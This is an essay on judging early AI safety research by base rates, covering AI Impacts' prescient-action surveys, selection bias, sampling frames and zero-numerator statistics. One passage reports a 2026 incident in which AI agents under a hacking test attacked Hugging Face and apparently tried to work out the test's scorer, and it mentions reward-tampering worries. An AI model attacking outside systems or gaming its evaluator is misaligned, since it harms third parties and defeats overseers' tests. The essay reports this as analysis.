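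That suggests an answer to AI Impacts' question. Efforts to address dangers that concern few scientists may be rare because people seldom organise against a danger until respected scientists take it seriously. But the evidence for this is thin, because a researcher who studies only efforts that took place cannot see how often the same conditions led to no effort.

### The 2020 survey

AI Impacts made a broader search a few years later. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa investigated 20 leads on efforts to deal with a problem a decade or more ahead. The leads came from web searches, friends and colleagues, and a bounty for promising suggestions. The whole project took 10 to 20 hours.

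Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each lead and scored it from 0 to 10 on Berger's six criteria and on the severity of the threat. A high score meant a close resemblance to AI risk, so a case with plenty of feedback scored low on feedback. He combined the scores as a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{20Y + 10F + 5P + 3N + 2C + 2S + 2V}{44}$$

Here $Y$ is the score for years in advance, $F$ for lack of feedback, $P$ for complex prediction, $N$ for novelty, $C$ for low scientific concern, $S$ for a specific solution and $V$ for severity. Years in advance and lack of feedback together make up 68% of the total. He also scored Szilárd's actions and Asilomar for comparison, because Grace had already studied both in depth.

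| Score | Cases |
|---|---|
| 7.24 | Szilárd's actions (for comparison) |
| 7.11 | Warnings about antibiotic resistance |
| 6.60–6.80 | Open Quantum Safe (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers), the Nordic Gene Bank, preparation for geomagnetic storms, Fukushima, Switzerland's National Redoubt |
| 5.76–6.14 | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, banana disease, a nuclear waste store, *The Population Bomb*, the year 2000 problem |
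| 5.70 | Asilomar (for comparison) |
| 4.88–5.29 | Cold War civil defence, preparations for a religious apocalypse |
| 3.22–4.18 | Hurricane Katrina, the Iran nuclear deal, the Moscow–Washington hotline, nineteenth-century English reforms, Clair Patterson's work on leaded petrol, the missile gap |

Korzekwa could not find enough information to score the remaining lead, a 2006 conference on encryption. The average score of 5.6 apparently includes the two comparison cases, since the other 19 average 5.5. No lead scored above Szilárd. AI Impacts concluded that it had found no clear example of prescient action, though six cases seemed worth further study.

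The ranking could easily change. Besides a best guess, Korzekwa gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high one was on average 80% above the low one. More than half the cases had a high estimate above his best guess for Szilárd. He had also spent only half an hour reading about each of the other cases, while Grace had written 72 pages on Szilárd.

The top-scoring lead shows how half an hour of research can go wrong. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin could make their microbes resistant. AI Impacts dated the first documented penicillin-resistant bacteria to more than 20 years later, which may be true of the bacteria behind many cases of pneumonia. But Fleming said in the same lecture that resistance had already occasionally developed in the body, and hospitals were finding resistant staphylococci within a few years.

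Such an error matters because the "years in advance" criterion makes up 20/44 of the overall score. A formula converted the number of years into a score of 2.75 for no lead time, 7.1 for 10 years and 9.6 for 20. If Korzekwa credited Fleming with 20 years and the correct figure was zero, the overall score should fall by (9.6 − 2.75) × 20/44, or 3.1 points. That would put antibiotic resistance at 4.0, just above the Moscow–Washington hotline.

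The weights also affect how to interpret the survey's main finding. AI Impacts reported that the cases fell short of AI risk mostly on years in advance and feedback, losing an average of 1.35 points on each. Years in advance had the highest average raw score of any criterion, and the cases lost so many points on it only because it counted for nearly half the total. The shortage of feedback is therefore the more reliable result.

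Lead time is hard to define for dangers that could happen at any time. AI Impacts had this problem with Fukushima, Hurricane Katrina and the Nordic seed vault. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year is on average a century away, but it has nearly a 10% chance of happening within ten years, so someone who prepares for it could be a century early or already too late.

### Resemblance is not success

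AI Impacts' scores measure how closely an effort's circumstances resembled those of AI safety work, not whether the effort helped, so its word "prescient" makes them easy to misread. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which in 1968 predicted mass famines that did not come, scored 5.99. Preparations for a religious apocalypse also scored higher than Clair Patterson, a geochemist whose evidence helped get lead out of petrol. Patterson scored 3.74 because he was responding to pollution that already existed.

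So the survey does not provide a base rate. Korzekwa noted whether each outcome was known, because more could be learned from cases with known outcomes, but he did not count successes. Counting them would have been difficult, since several of the most promising cases were undecided. Quantum computers could not yet break the encryption in common use, no geomagnetic storm had tested the preparations for a catastrophic one, and the banana fungus was still spreading. AI Impacts was also unsure what effect Fleming's warning had. A search for efforts made far ahead of a danger will tend to find undecided cases, because such dangers take so long to arrive.

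The leads were also cases that people remembered. A web search finds efforts that somebody wrote about, colleagues suggest efforts they have heard of, and a bounty for promising leads gives people little reason to look for an obscure project that achieved nothing. The criteria were neutral about outcomes, but Korzekwa could apply them only to these remembered cases.

### Why the cases had so much feedback

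The average score for lack of feedback was 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Some cases that had seemed likely to lack feedback turned out to have useful feedback. People preparing New Orleans for a major hurricane could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss, planning a mountain redoubt, could see from other countries' wars which weapons and tactics worked.

Assuming its cases were representative, AI Impacts offered two interpretations. The first is that feedback may be abundant almost everywhere, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect to get some. The second is that AI risk may be unusual, because a mistake with a powerful enough system could be impossible to correct. AI Impacts pointed to arguments for the second interpretation, such as Yudkowsky's dialogue about rockets.

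*Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises AI Impacts' conversations with four researchers who were optimistic about AI safety. They thought that the problem would become easier once people had more evidence about powerful systems, and that machine learning researchers would then try to fix it.

A simpler explanation is that the cases were not representative. Feedback helps people succeed and leaves records of each attempt, so efforts with feedback are probably easier to remember. Suppose people remember 50 of 100 efforts that had plenty of feedback, but only 5 of 100 that had almost none. Then 91% of the remembered efforts (50 of 55) would have had plenty of feedback, compared with half of all efforts. If the cases were selected this way, the result would be weak evidence about how much feedback to expect in AI, or about whether AI is unusual.

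### Do the criteria still fit?

Berger and Grace described AI safety work as it looked in 2015. Much of the work since 2000 fitted the description fairly well, although some was less specific than the criteria require. Grace noted that basic research on decision theory, unlike methods for containing a dangerous system, would be valuable even if AI posed no danger.

Scientific concern about AI risk began to grow almost as soon as Grace described it as low. Researchers met in Puerto Rico in 2015 to discuss the risks, and in January 2017 CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reported that "AI leaders" had met at Asilomar for a follow-up conference. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

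By 2026 the concern had reached the people who run the AI companies. In July of that year, henryaj wrote in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that the leaders of basically every frontier laboratory were calling for an agreement to slow or pause development. This was an overstatement, since the latest example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had by henryaj's own account proposed only a regulator to vet models that companies chose to submit. In September Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). But that same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the industry to coordinate its pace. Experts still disagree about how large the danger is, but the field no longer meets the criterion of low scientific concern.

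Feedback has changed even more since 2008, when someone who proved a theorem about hypothetical agents had no system to try it on. In 2026 a safeguard can fail in public within days of being needed. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. As henryaj recounts, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff used an openly available Chinese model instead.

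OpenAI (2026) later concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the attackers were probably its own agents, which were taking part in a test of their hacking skills, and not an open or tampered-with model, as henryaj had assumed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Researchers already worried in 2016 that a system would tamper with the sensor reporting its reward, but they had to rely mostly on arguments, without the logs that researchers can study in 2026.

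Whether this counts as the feedback Berger had in mind depends on a distinction in Grace's analysis of Asilomar. People can get useful feedback about a disaster that must never happen by measuring something they know is tied to it. Her example was an ocean current that keeps Europe warm. If scientists know that carbon dioxide affects the chance that the current will stop, they can learn from measuring carbon dioxide even if the current never slows. The behaviour of present AI systems could provide the same kind of feedback, but only if it is a good guide to the behaviour of much more capable systems. The optimists AI Impacts interviewed expected it to be, while Yudkowsky's argument depends on doubting it.

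| Criterion | Typical work of 2000–2016 | Typical work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Met | Partly met, since smaller incidents now occur |
| Low scientific concern | Met until about 2015 | Not met |
| Complex prediction | Met | Met for much more capable systems, less so for present ones |
| Specific solution | Partly met | Often not met, since companies use the methods to improve products |
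| Little feedback | Met | Not met for present systems, disputed for an irreversible failure |
| Early action | Met | Mostly not met |

The AI safety research of 2005, which had little feedback, belongs to a different reference class from present work on working models. When sceptics cite a lack of successful precedents for work with little feedback, their argument applies to the 2005 research but applies poorly to testing safeguards on working models now. Equally, if work on present systems proves useful, that won't show that starting in 2005 was worthwhile.

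### The early field as a precedent

People now cite early AI safety work in other arguments, and they already remember it selectively. According to henryaj, Vox journalist Dylan Matthews recently admitted that he had been wrong about AI. Matthews had gone to a conference in 2015 where people worried about superintelligence, and he did not take the idea seriously because it was weird. This account presents the early field as an example of foresight that sensible people failed to recognise.

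Defenders of AI safety work have also cited distinguished predecessors. *AGI Safety*, a talk introducing a research workshop, traces the concern about losing control of AI back to Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, while acknowledging that the problem was then purely conceptual. Minsky also appears in the history of AI hype, because *Life* quoted him as expecting human-level intelligence within eight years. Writers can present him as foresighted or foolish by choosing which of his remarks to repeat.

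Individual researchers get similar treatment. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, began a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grant-maker, by telling her she had been "very on the ball" in an interview two and a half years earlier. He may well have been right, but hosts seldom invite guests back to discuss what they got wrong.

henryaj agrees that the early worriers were right about the danger but thinks this may have made things worse. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both been early members of the effective altruism movement, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique. It trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and companies used it to turn language models into useful assistants. People from the same movement also worked out how predictably models improve with scale, which made huge training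 runs a safer investment. Amodei pushed for such a run at OpenAI while many colleagues doubted it would work, and he then left to found Anthropic, which builds frontier models of its own.

henryaj admits it is uncertain how much later the technology would have arrived without the early worriers. Researchers had trained simpler systems on human feedback for years. henryaj doubts that anyone else was eager to spend millions on training language models, but Google released one with 11 billion parameters in 2019, the year before OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. The early worriers could have brought the technology forward by several years or by a few months, and there is no way to test which.

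His verdict also depends on how the case is framed. Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues published their work on human feedback in 2017, and the research on scale came in 2020. Both count only if the case includes everything the movement's members went on to do, not just the research of 2000 to 2016. Even the narrower framing does not fully absolve the early field, because MIRI began in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. It turned to the dangers around 2003.

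Like the field's defenders, henryaj relies on Szilárd. He suggests that the worriers should have begun with Szilárd's "first plan", secrecy, before moving to his second, urging the American government to build the bomb. But Szilárd was still persuading colleagues to withhold results in 1940, after the letter to Roosevelt, so he had not given up the first plan for the second. The simplified precedent makes the choice between secrecy and development look more clear-cut than it was.

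More systematic retrospectives have gaps too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people in the field about the field's aims. Many criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to respond. Everyone invited already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so people who had rejected the idea had no chance to say whether the early work changed anything. The study acknowledges both problems, which few people do when they recall the period from memory.

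The stories of foresight and of complicity support opposite views of whether the early field did good, but both are about people and ideas that had large effects. Suppose the field produced 500 projects, of which 5 did great good, 5 did great harm and 490 changed almost nothing. If people remember 80% of the consequential projects and 1% of the rest, they will remember on average 4 good ones, 4 harmful ones and about 5 that made almost no difference. More than 60% of the remembered projects will be consequential, compared with 2% of all projects. People could then argue for years about whether the early field helped or harmed without noticing that most of its projects had almost no effect.

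## What a fair base rate would look like

To count the projects that changed nothing, researchers need a list that includes them. They also need to choose their criteria for judging the projects before they learn how each one turned out. Nobody seems to have done this for safety work on distant dangers, although researchers have used parts of the method on medical grants.

### Defining the class

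A fair base rate has to start with a reference class, which should be defined only by features that people could see at the time. "Research on a danger that the researchers expected to be at least 15 years away" meets this condition, but "pioneering research" doesn't, because people usually call research pioneering only after it has succeeded. Someone in 1900 could have listed the people trying to build a flying machine, but would have had no reason to pick out the Wright brothers.

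A fair base rate would measure lead time from the start of a project to the date when its researchers expected the danger to arrive. Measuring to the actual arrival would inadvertently exclude every false alarm from the class, because a danger that never arrives has no arrival date.

For a comparison with the AI safety work of 2000 to 2016, the reference class might contain projects begun between 1950 and 1985 in which researchers tried to reduce harm from a technology nobody had yet built, and expected the danger to be at least 15 years away. Every project would then have had at least 40 years to prove useful. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a 1952 study of accidents at commercial nuclear power stations, because experimental reactors were already running but no commercial station was. Someone who doesn't know how the study turned out should decide whether to include it.

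### Finding a list

Researchers next have to choose a *sampling frame*, the list from which they draw their cases, before looking at outcomes. A commenter on MIRI's 2013 summary of Jonah Sinick's project suggested avoiding selection bias by choosing a field and studying something like "the first 100 studies listed in a search" of a particular database with particular keywords.

Taking the first 100 search results was a better plan than brainstorming, because anyone can repeat a search and the searcher can't leave out the dull results. But many databases list the most cited or most relevant results first, so the first 100 could be the best-remembered ones. Drawing 100 at random from all the results would solve this.

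Another commenter was puzzled that MIRI had left out five-year plans and peace settlements. Governments record these whether or not they work, so lists of them include failures. The Vienna settlement of 1815 came almost a century before the next war on that scale, while the Versailles settlement lasted only two decades. But treaty writers have power and are dealing with a danger they have just lived through, so their success rate would be a poor guide to the prospects of a few researchers worried about a machine that hasn't been built.

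A funder's list of grants comes closer to providing a fair base rate, because the funder writes it before anyone knows the results. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) studied 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced articles that later patents cited (8.4% and 30.8% of 365,380 grants, according to SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows science policy). Li and colleagues also found that basic research was about as likely as applied research to contribute to a patent, which studies tracing back from successes could not show.

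A patent doesn't prove that anyone benefited, and few of these grants concerned distant dangers. The study was also possible only because a computer can match grants to patents. Finding out whether a safety project changed anything usually means reading documents and interviewing people, so researchers would have to study a sample of projects.

RAND Europe (2011) did this for research on heart disease and stroke. It studied 29 grants that funders in Australia, Canada and Britain awarded between 1989 and 1993, and looked at their effects 15 to 20 years later. It selected the grants at random within groups, aiming to include both high-impact and low-impact ones. This is a good way to learn what distinguishes the two, but the unweighted share of successes in such a sample is not a base rate.

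Suppose a funder made 400 grants, and a quick survey suggests that 40 of them had a high impact. Researchers study 15 of those 40 closely and find that 9 were useful, then study 14 of the other 360 and find that 1 was. Of the 29 grants studied, 10 were useful, or 34%. Applying each group's rate to the whole group gives about 24 useful grants among the 40 and 26 among the 360, so the rate for all 400 is about 12%.

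### What each list leaves out

| Frame | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A funder's grant list | Funded projects, including those that came to nothing | Rejected proposals, unpaid work, research inside companies |
| Conference proceedings | Finished work that reviewers accepted | Abandoned projects, rejected papers, most work by outsiders |
| A database search | Publications that use the chosen words | Unpublished work, and work that used other words |
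| Collections of public predictions | Claims that somebody thought worth printing | Quiet preparation, and people who saw no danger |
| Declassified government files | Some secret projects | Files that are still secret or that somebody destroyed |

Several of these would miss early AI safety work. Much of it appeared as blog posts or technical reports on an organisation's own website, so conference proceedings would not include it. A database search for "AI alignment" would miss older work on "Friendly AI", the term MIRI used in its early years.

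Collections of public predictions may also overrepresent short timelines. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people who expect human-level AI within a decade will worry about it more than people who expect it in a century, and so will talk about it more. Publishers probably prefer the more alarming claims too. Someone collecting predictions may also pass over a statement that AI won't arrive by a given date, because it looks less like a prediction than a statement that it will. A search for early warnings would probably be biased in the same way, since it would find the people who raised an alarm and miss those who investigated a danger and found nothing to fear.

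Secret work is the hardest to include. Someone searching published British patents in 1940 would not have found Szilárd's. The more successful part of his secrecy campaign was persuading people not to publish, and a sampling frame built from publications would miss it. Outsiders can't detect such a campaign if it works completely.

Comparing two lists gives a rough idea of how many projects both have missed. Suppose a grant list contains 60 projects on some subject, a database search finds 50, and 20 projects are on both. The search found a third of the projects on the grant list. If it also found a third of the projects not on the grant list, there were 150 projects in total, and 60 of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because well-known projects tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. This method can't count secret projects,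 because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

No single sampling frame is good enough for early safety work. Combining a grant list with a random sample of search results would probably be the best practical choice, provided researchers report the rate for each separately. If the two rates differ greatly, the result depends heavily on which source is used.

### Grading the projects

Researchers then have to define the grades of usefulness and choose the date at which to judge each project, and either choice can reverse a verdict. A project might count as *used directly* if the people responsible for controlling the danger adopted its method or finding, and as *used in part* if they adopted later work that built on it. It would be *undecided* if the danger or technology has not arrived, and *unused* otherwise. Researchers should also record harm, since a safety project can speed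 up the technology it was meant to make safe.

At least two judges should grade each project without seeing each other's grades. The amount of disagreement then shows how much the rate depends on who is judging. When successes are rare, however, the plain share of matching grades is misleading. Suppose two judges each pick out 3 of 60 projects as directly used, but only one project is on both lists. They agree about 56 of the 60, or 93%. If they had picked three projects each at random, they would still have agreed about 90.5% of the projects on average. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the actual agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

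$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.933 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.3$$

Perfect agreement would give 1 and chance agreement would give 0, so these judges barely agree on what counts as direct use. They should refine the definition on practice cases before grading the real ones.

For some early AI safety work, people recorded judgements before anyone could know what it would lead to. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them from outside the organisation, assess recent MIRI papers as part of a grant decision. Soares (2016), responding for MIRI, published the predictions he had made about how the review would go and an account of MIRI's research methods that Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in advance. The reviewers judged the papers themselves rather than their eventual usefulness, but anyone who now traced what each paper led to could check whether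 the reviewers' opinions had predicted it.

### Sixty invented projects

Suppose that researchers follow this procedure and draw 60 projects of equal cost.

| Grade | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used directly | 3 | 5% |
| Used in part | 9 | 15% |
| Undecided | 12 | 20% |
| Unused | 36 | 60% |

The success rate is 5% if only direct use counts and 20% if partial use counts as well. There is a similar gap between the NIH grants that led directly to patents and those that produced articles cited in patents. Both success rates are correct, but giving only one would let a report's writers choose the conclusion.

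These figures treat all 12 undecided projects as failures. If all 12 came into direct use, the strict rate would be 15 in 60, or 25%. Leaving them out gives 3 in 48, about 6%, but this assumes that undecided projects will succeed as often as the others, which may be wrong. The projects that looked furthest ahead are the most likely to be undecided, and they also most resemble early AI safety work. The strict rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

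The researchers would still have to account for counterfactual impact. For each project in direct use, they would look for other groups working on the same idea at the time and estimate how soon one of them would have arrived at it. If they concluded that two of the three uses would have happened anyway, only one project in 60 would count as having made a difference, and the rate would fall to 1.7%.

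The evidence usually allows a finer judgment than yes or no, so the researchers could estimate the chance that each use depended on the project. If the chances for three uses are 90%, 30% and 10%, the expected number that depended on the projects is 1.3, which gives a rate of 2.2%. The researchers should publish these estimates next to the plain count, because readers can more easily check whether somebody used a method than whether somebody else would have invented it.

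### Why the hit rate cannot settle the funding

A success rate of 1.7% sounds like a reason to stop. But if the one project that made a difference repaid 100 times its cost, and the other 59 repaid nothing, the 60 projects together returned 100 units for every 60 spent, or about 1.7 times their cost. (The two figures look alike only because the payoff is a round 100.)

If $h$ is the share of projects that make a difference and $m$ is the average payoff of those projects, as a multiple of what one project costs, the return on each unit spent is

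$$R = h \times m$$

If one project in 60 succeeds, the portfolio breaks even if that success returns 60 times its cost. A portfolio in which 20% of projects succeeded and each success returned three times its cost would lose 40% of the money spent. A funder who compared only the success rates would choose the second portfolio, even though it has the worse return.

Funders of early AI safety work could reasonably say this is their situation, since they expect rare successes to be worth a great deal. But then the case for funding depends on $m$, which is harder to estimate than $h$. Researchers can estimate $h$ by counting how many projects somebody used, but to estimate $m$ they have to put a value on a disaster that did not happen.

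One extreme case can also dominate the result. If the Ford Foundation's grant for its Indian think tank were in a sample of 60, it would probably outweigh the other 59 many times over, because the recovery it influenced was worth trillions of dollars by Lant Pritchett's unconfirmed account. More often, the sample will miss the extreme case. Suppose one project in 1,000 repays 5,000 times its cost. Those projects alone would return five times the cost of the whole class, but 94% of samples of 60 would not contain one.

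The main practical reason for recording harm is that it can be just as lopsided. If one of the 36 unused projects in the example had sped up a dangerous technology and done damage worth 50 times its cost, the return on the 60 projects would fall from 1.7 to 0.8.

Even a reliable return of 1.7 would not be enough to decide what to do with the next grant. The funder may have a better use for the money, and the next project may be worse than the average past one if earlier funders picked the best ideas. Still, a low hit rate is a reason to spread the money over many projects, since with ten projects and a rate of 1.7%, the chance of no success is about 85%.

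### What twenty failures allow

Suppose that researchers have time for only 20 cases, draw them fairly, and find no success. The result looks like strong evidence that early work is useless. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of drawing 20 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.14$$

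Even if early work succeeded one time in seven, a fair sample of 20 cases would contain no successes about 5% of the time.

Doctors have the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. In 1983 a Canadian statistician, Hanley, published a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the rate at roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that every practising surgeon know it. For 20 cases it gives 15%, which is close enough. Some software gives about 17%. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its program allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range, but a rate can't be below zero, so the supposed 95% limit is really a 97.5% limit.

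Researchers would need 59 cases without a success to rule out a success rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%. If each success repays 100 times its cost, early work breaks even at a success rate of 1%, so sceptics would need about 300 consecutive failures to show that it loses money. Defenders would find it no easier to show that it makes money, because one success that made a difference in the 60-project example is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.04% to 9%. At the same payoff per success, early work could return anything from 4% of its cost to nine times its cost.

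The upper limit of 14% is far too generous for a funder's calculation, because the event being counted is a success. Assuming the highest plausible rate is careful in surgery, where the event is a complication. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that treating the upper limit as a cautious figure can backfire when it is used in a decision. If a success repaid 30 times its cost, a rate of 14% would imply a return of more than four times the cost, even though all 20 attempts had failed.

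Alternatively, a funder can take a Bayesian approach, starting with a *prior*, which describes how likely each possible success rate seemed beforehand, and revising it in light of the 20 failures. Statisticians have proposed several priors that are meant to express no opinion, but Winkler and colleagues point out that these can lead to conflicting conclusions. One common choice treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and gives an expected rate of 4.5% after 20 failures. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.4%. With a payoff of 30, the first implies a return of about 1.4, which favors funding the work, and the second implies a return of about 0.7, which does not.

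Winkler and colleagues conclude that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and recommend a prior that uses all the available information. There is little information for early safety work. Someone might start from the 5% of promising medical findings that led to a licensed treatment within about 20 years, and give that figure the weight of 20 cases. After 20 failures, the estimate would be 2.5%. An optimist who started from 20% with the same weight would end at 10%. With a payoff of 30, the optimist would fund the work and the other person wouldn't, so 20 failures would not settle whether to fund it.

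### The reference class problem

A larger sample reduces these errors but doesn't determine which class early AI safety work belongs to. Someone could describe MIRI's 2005 research as work on a distant danger, as mathematics done ahead of its application, or as a warning from people outside the established profession. All three descriptions are accurate, and each class could have a different success rate. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

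Philosophers used to regard the reference class problem mainly as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency. A smoker's age group and smokers as a whole die at different rates, so a frequentist has to explain which rate is that smoker's chance of dying next year. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other theories of probability have their own versions of the problem. He thinks the theories that escape it do so by leaving it unclear why anyone should use probability as a guide to action.

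A funder might try to avoid choosing a reference class by stating a personal degree of belief that a project will succeed. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller similarly suggested that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should constrain the belief, and that this leads back to choosing a class. The funder has to make the same decision about past projects.

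Hájek offers a partial solution. He thinks probability is always conditional, so a project has no single true chance of success, only different chances given different descriptions of it. This removes the puzzle about which rate is real, but he concedes that people still have to decide which to act on.

The traditional advice is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For AI safety, that class may be very small. Suppose that 30 of 300 projects on distant dangers succeeded, but only five of the 300 were mathematical work on a technology nobody had built, and two of those five succeeded. The rates are 10% and 40%, and neither is satisfactory. The larger class ignores a difference that might matter, and five cases are too few to trust. A compromise is to start from 10%, give it the weight of, say, 20 cases, and then add the five:

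$$\frac{20 \times 0.10 + 2}{20 + 5} = 16\%$$

The weight of 20 is a judgement about how similar the narrow class is to the broad one, and a weight of 5 would give 25%. Researchers can at least name the classes before they look at outcomes and publish a rate for each. The choice of class would hardly matter if every plausible class gave a rate between 3% and 8%, but if the rates ranged from 1% to 40%, readers would know that an argument citing only one rate depended mostly on the choice of class.

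### The "outside view"

People who cite precedents often say they are taking the *outside view*, which originally meant setting aside the details of a case and looking at how a reference class of similar cases turned out. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that the term had spread far beyond this, to extending a trend, deferring to experts, drawing an analogy or doubting a claim because it sounds weird. Research on forecasting supports the use of reference classes, and he thought the other methods had gained undeserved credibility by sharing the name.

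Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, did not object to reference classes, or to most of the other methods people call the "outside view", in the right circumstances. He wanted people to drop the phrase and name the method instead, because anyone who claims to have a reference class can then be asked which class it is and why they chose it. People who make the usual arguments from history have poor answers to both questions. Sceptics who cite horse manure and defenders who cite Szilárd are making analogies, which can be worth making, but they have not counted a class of cases and so do not have a base rate.

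In later reviews of *Taboo "Outside View"* on LessWrong, one reader agreed with much of the advice but thought a permanent ban on the term went too far, since people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism" and nobody proposes to give those up. This reviewer would have asked people only to consider whether they could be more specific. Another reader had kept using "outside view" and "inside view" for what seemed a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either was better. Kokotajlo called the milder advice very sensible but stood by his original version. He thought much depended on whether the ban helped or hurt conversations, and readers had given him conflicting reports about that.

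One critic gave a different reply, that people use reference classes too little. For example, some people argued that AI had just reached insect-level intelligence, at about the time computers matched the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive once computers match the human brain. The critic pointed out that Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom had made similar claims about insect-level intelligence decades earlier. Anyone who had looked at these earlier claims would have been slower to trust the new one. That seems right, and a rough class was enough, although the critic recalled these cases from memory rather than drawing them from a list.

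Yudkowsky proposed a stricter test. Comparing a new case to a class is an analogy, he wrote, if the case differs from the members more than they differ from one another, however many members the class has. The experiments that support reference classes involve predictions such as how late someone will finish their Christmas shopping this year, based on how late they finished in other years. By this standard, even a perfect study of 300 past projects might be weak evidence about advanced AI. Another commenter objected that treating this year as similar to past years is also a judgement, though an easier one, so the two comparisons differ only in degree.

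Researchers could use past projects to partly test how well a success rate applies to a new field. For example, they could predict the success rate of nuclear technology projects using only the projects on biology and computing, then do the same for each of the other fields. If the predictions were usually close, that would be some reason to extend the rate to AI, despite its differences. If one field's rate didn't help predict another's, it would be hard to argue that their average is a good guide to AI.
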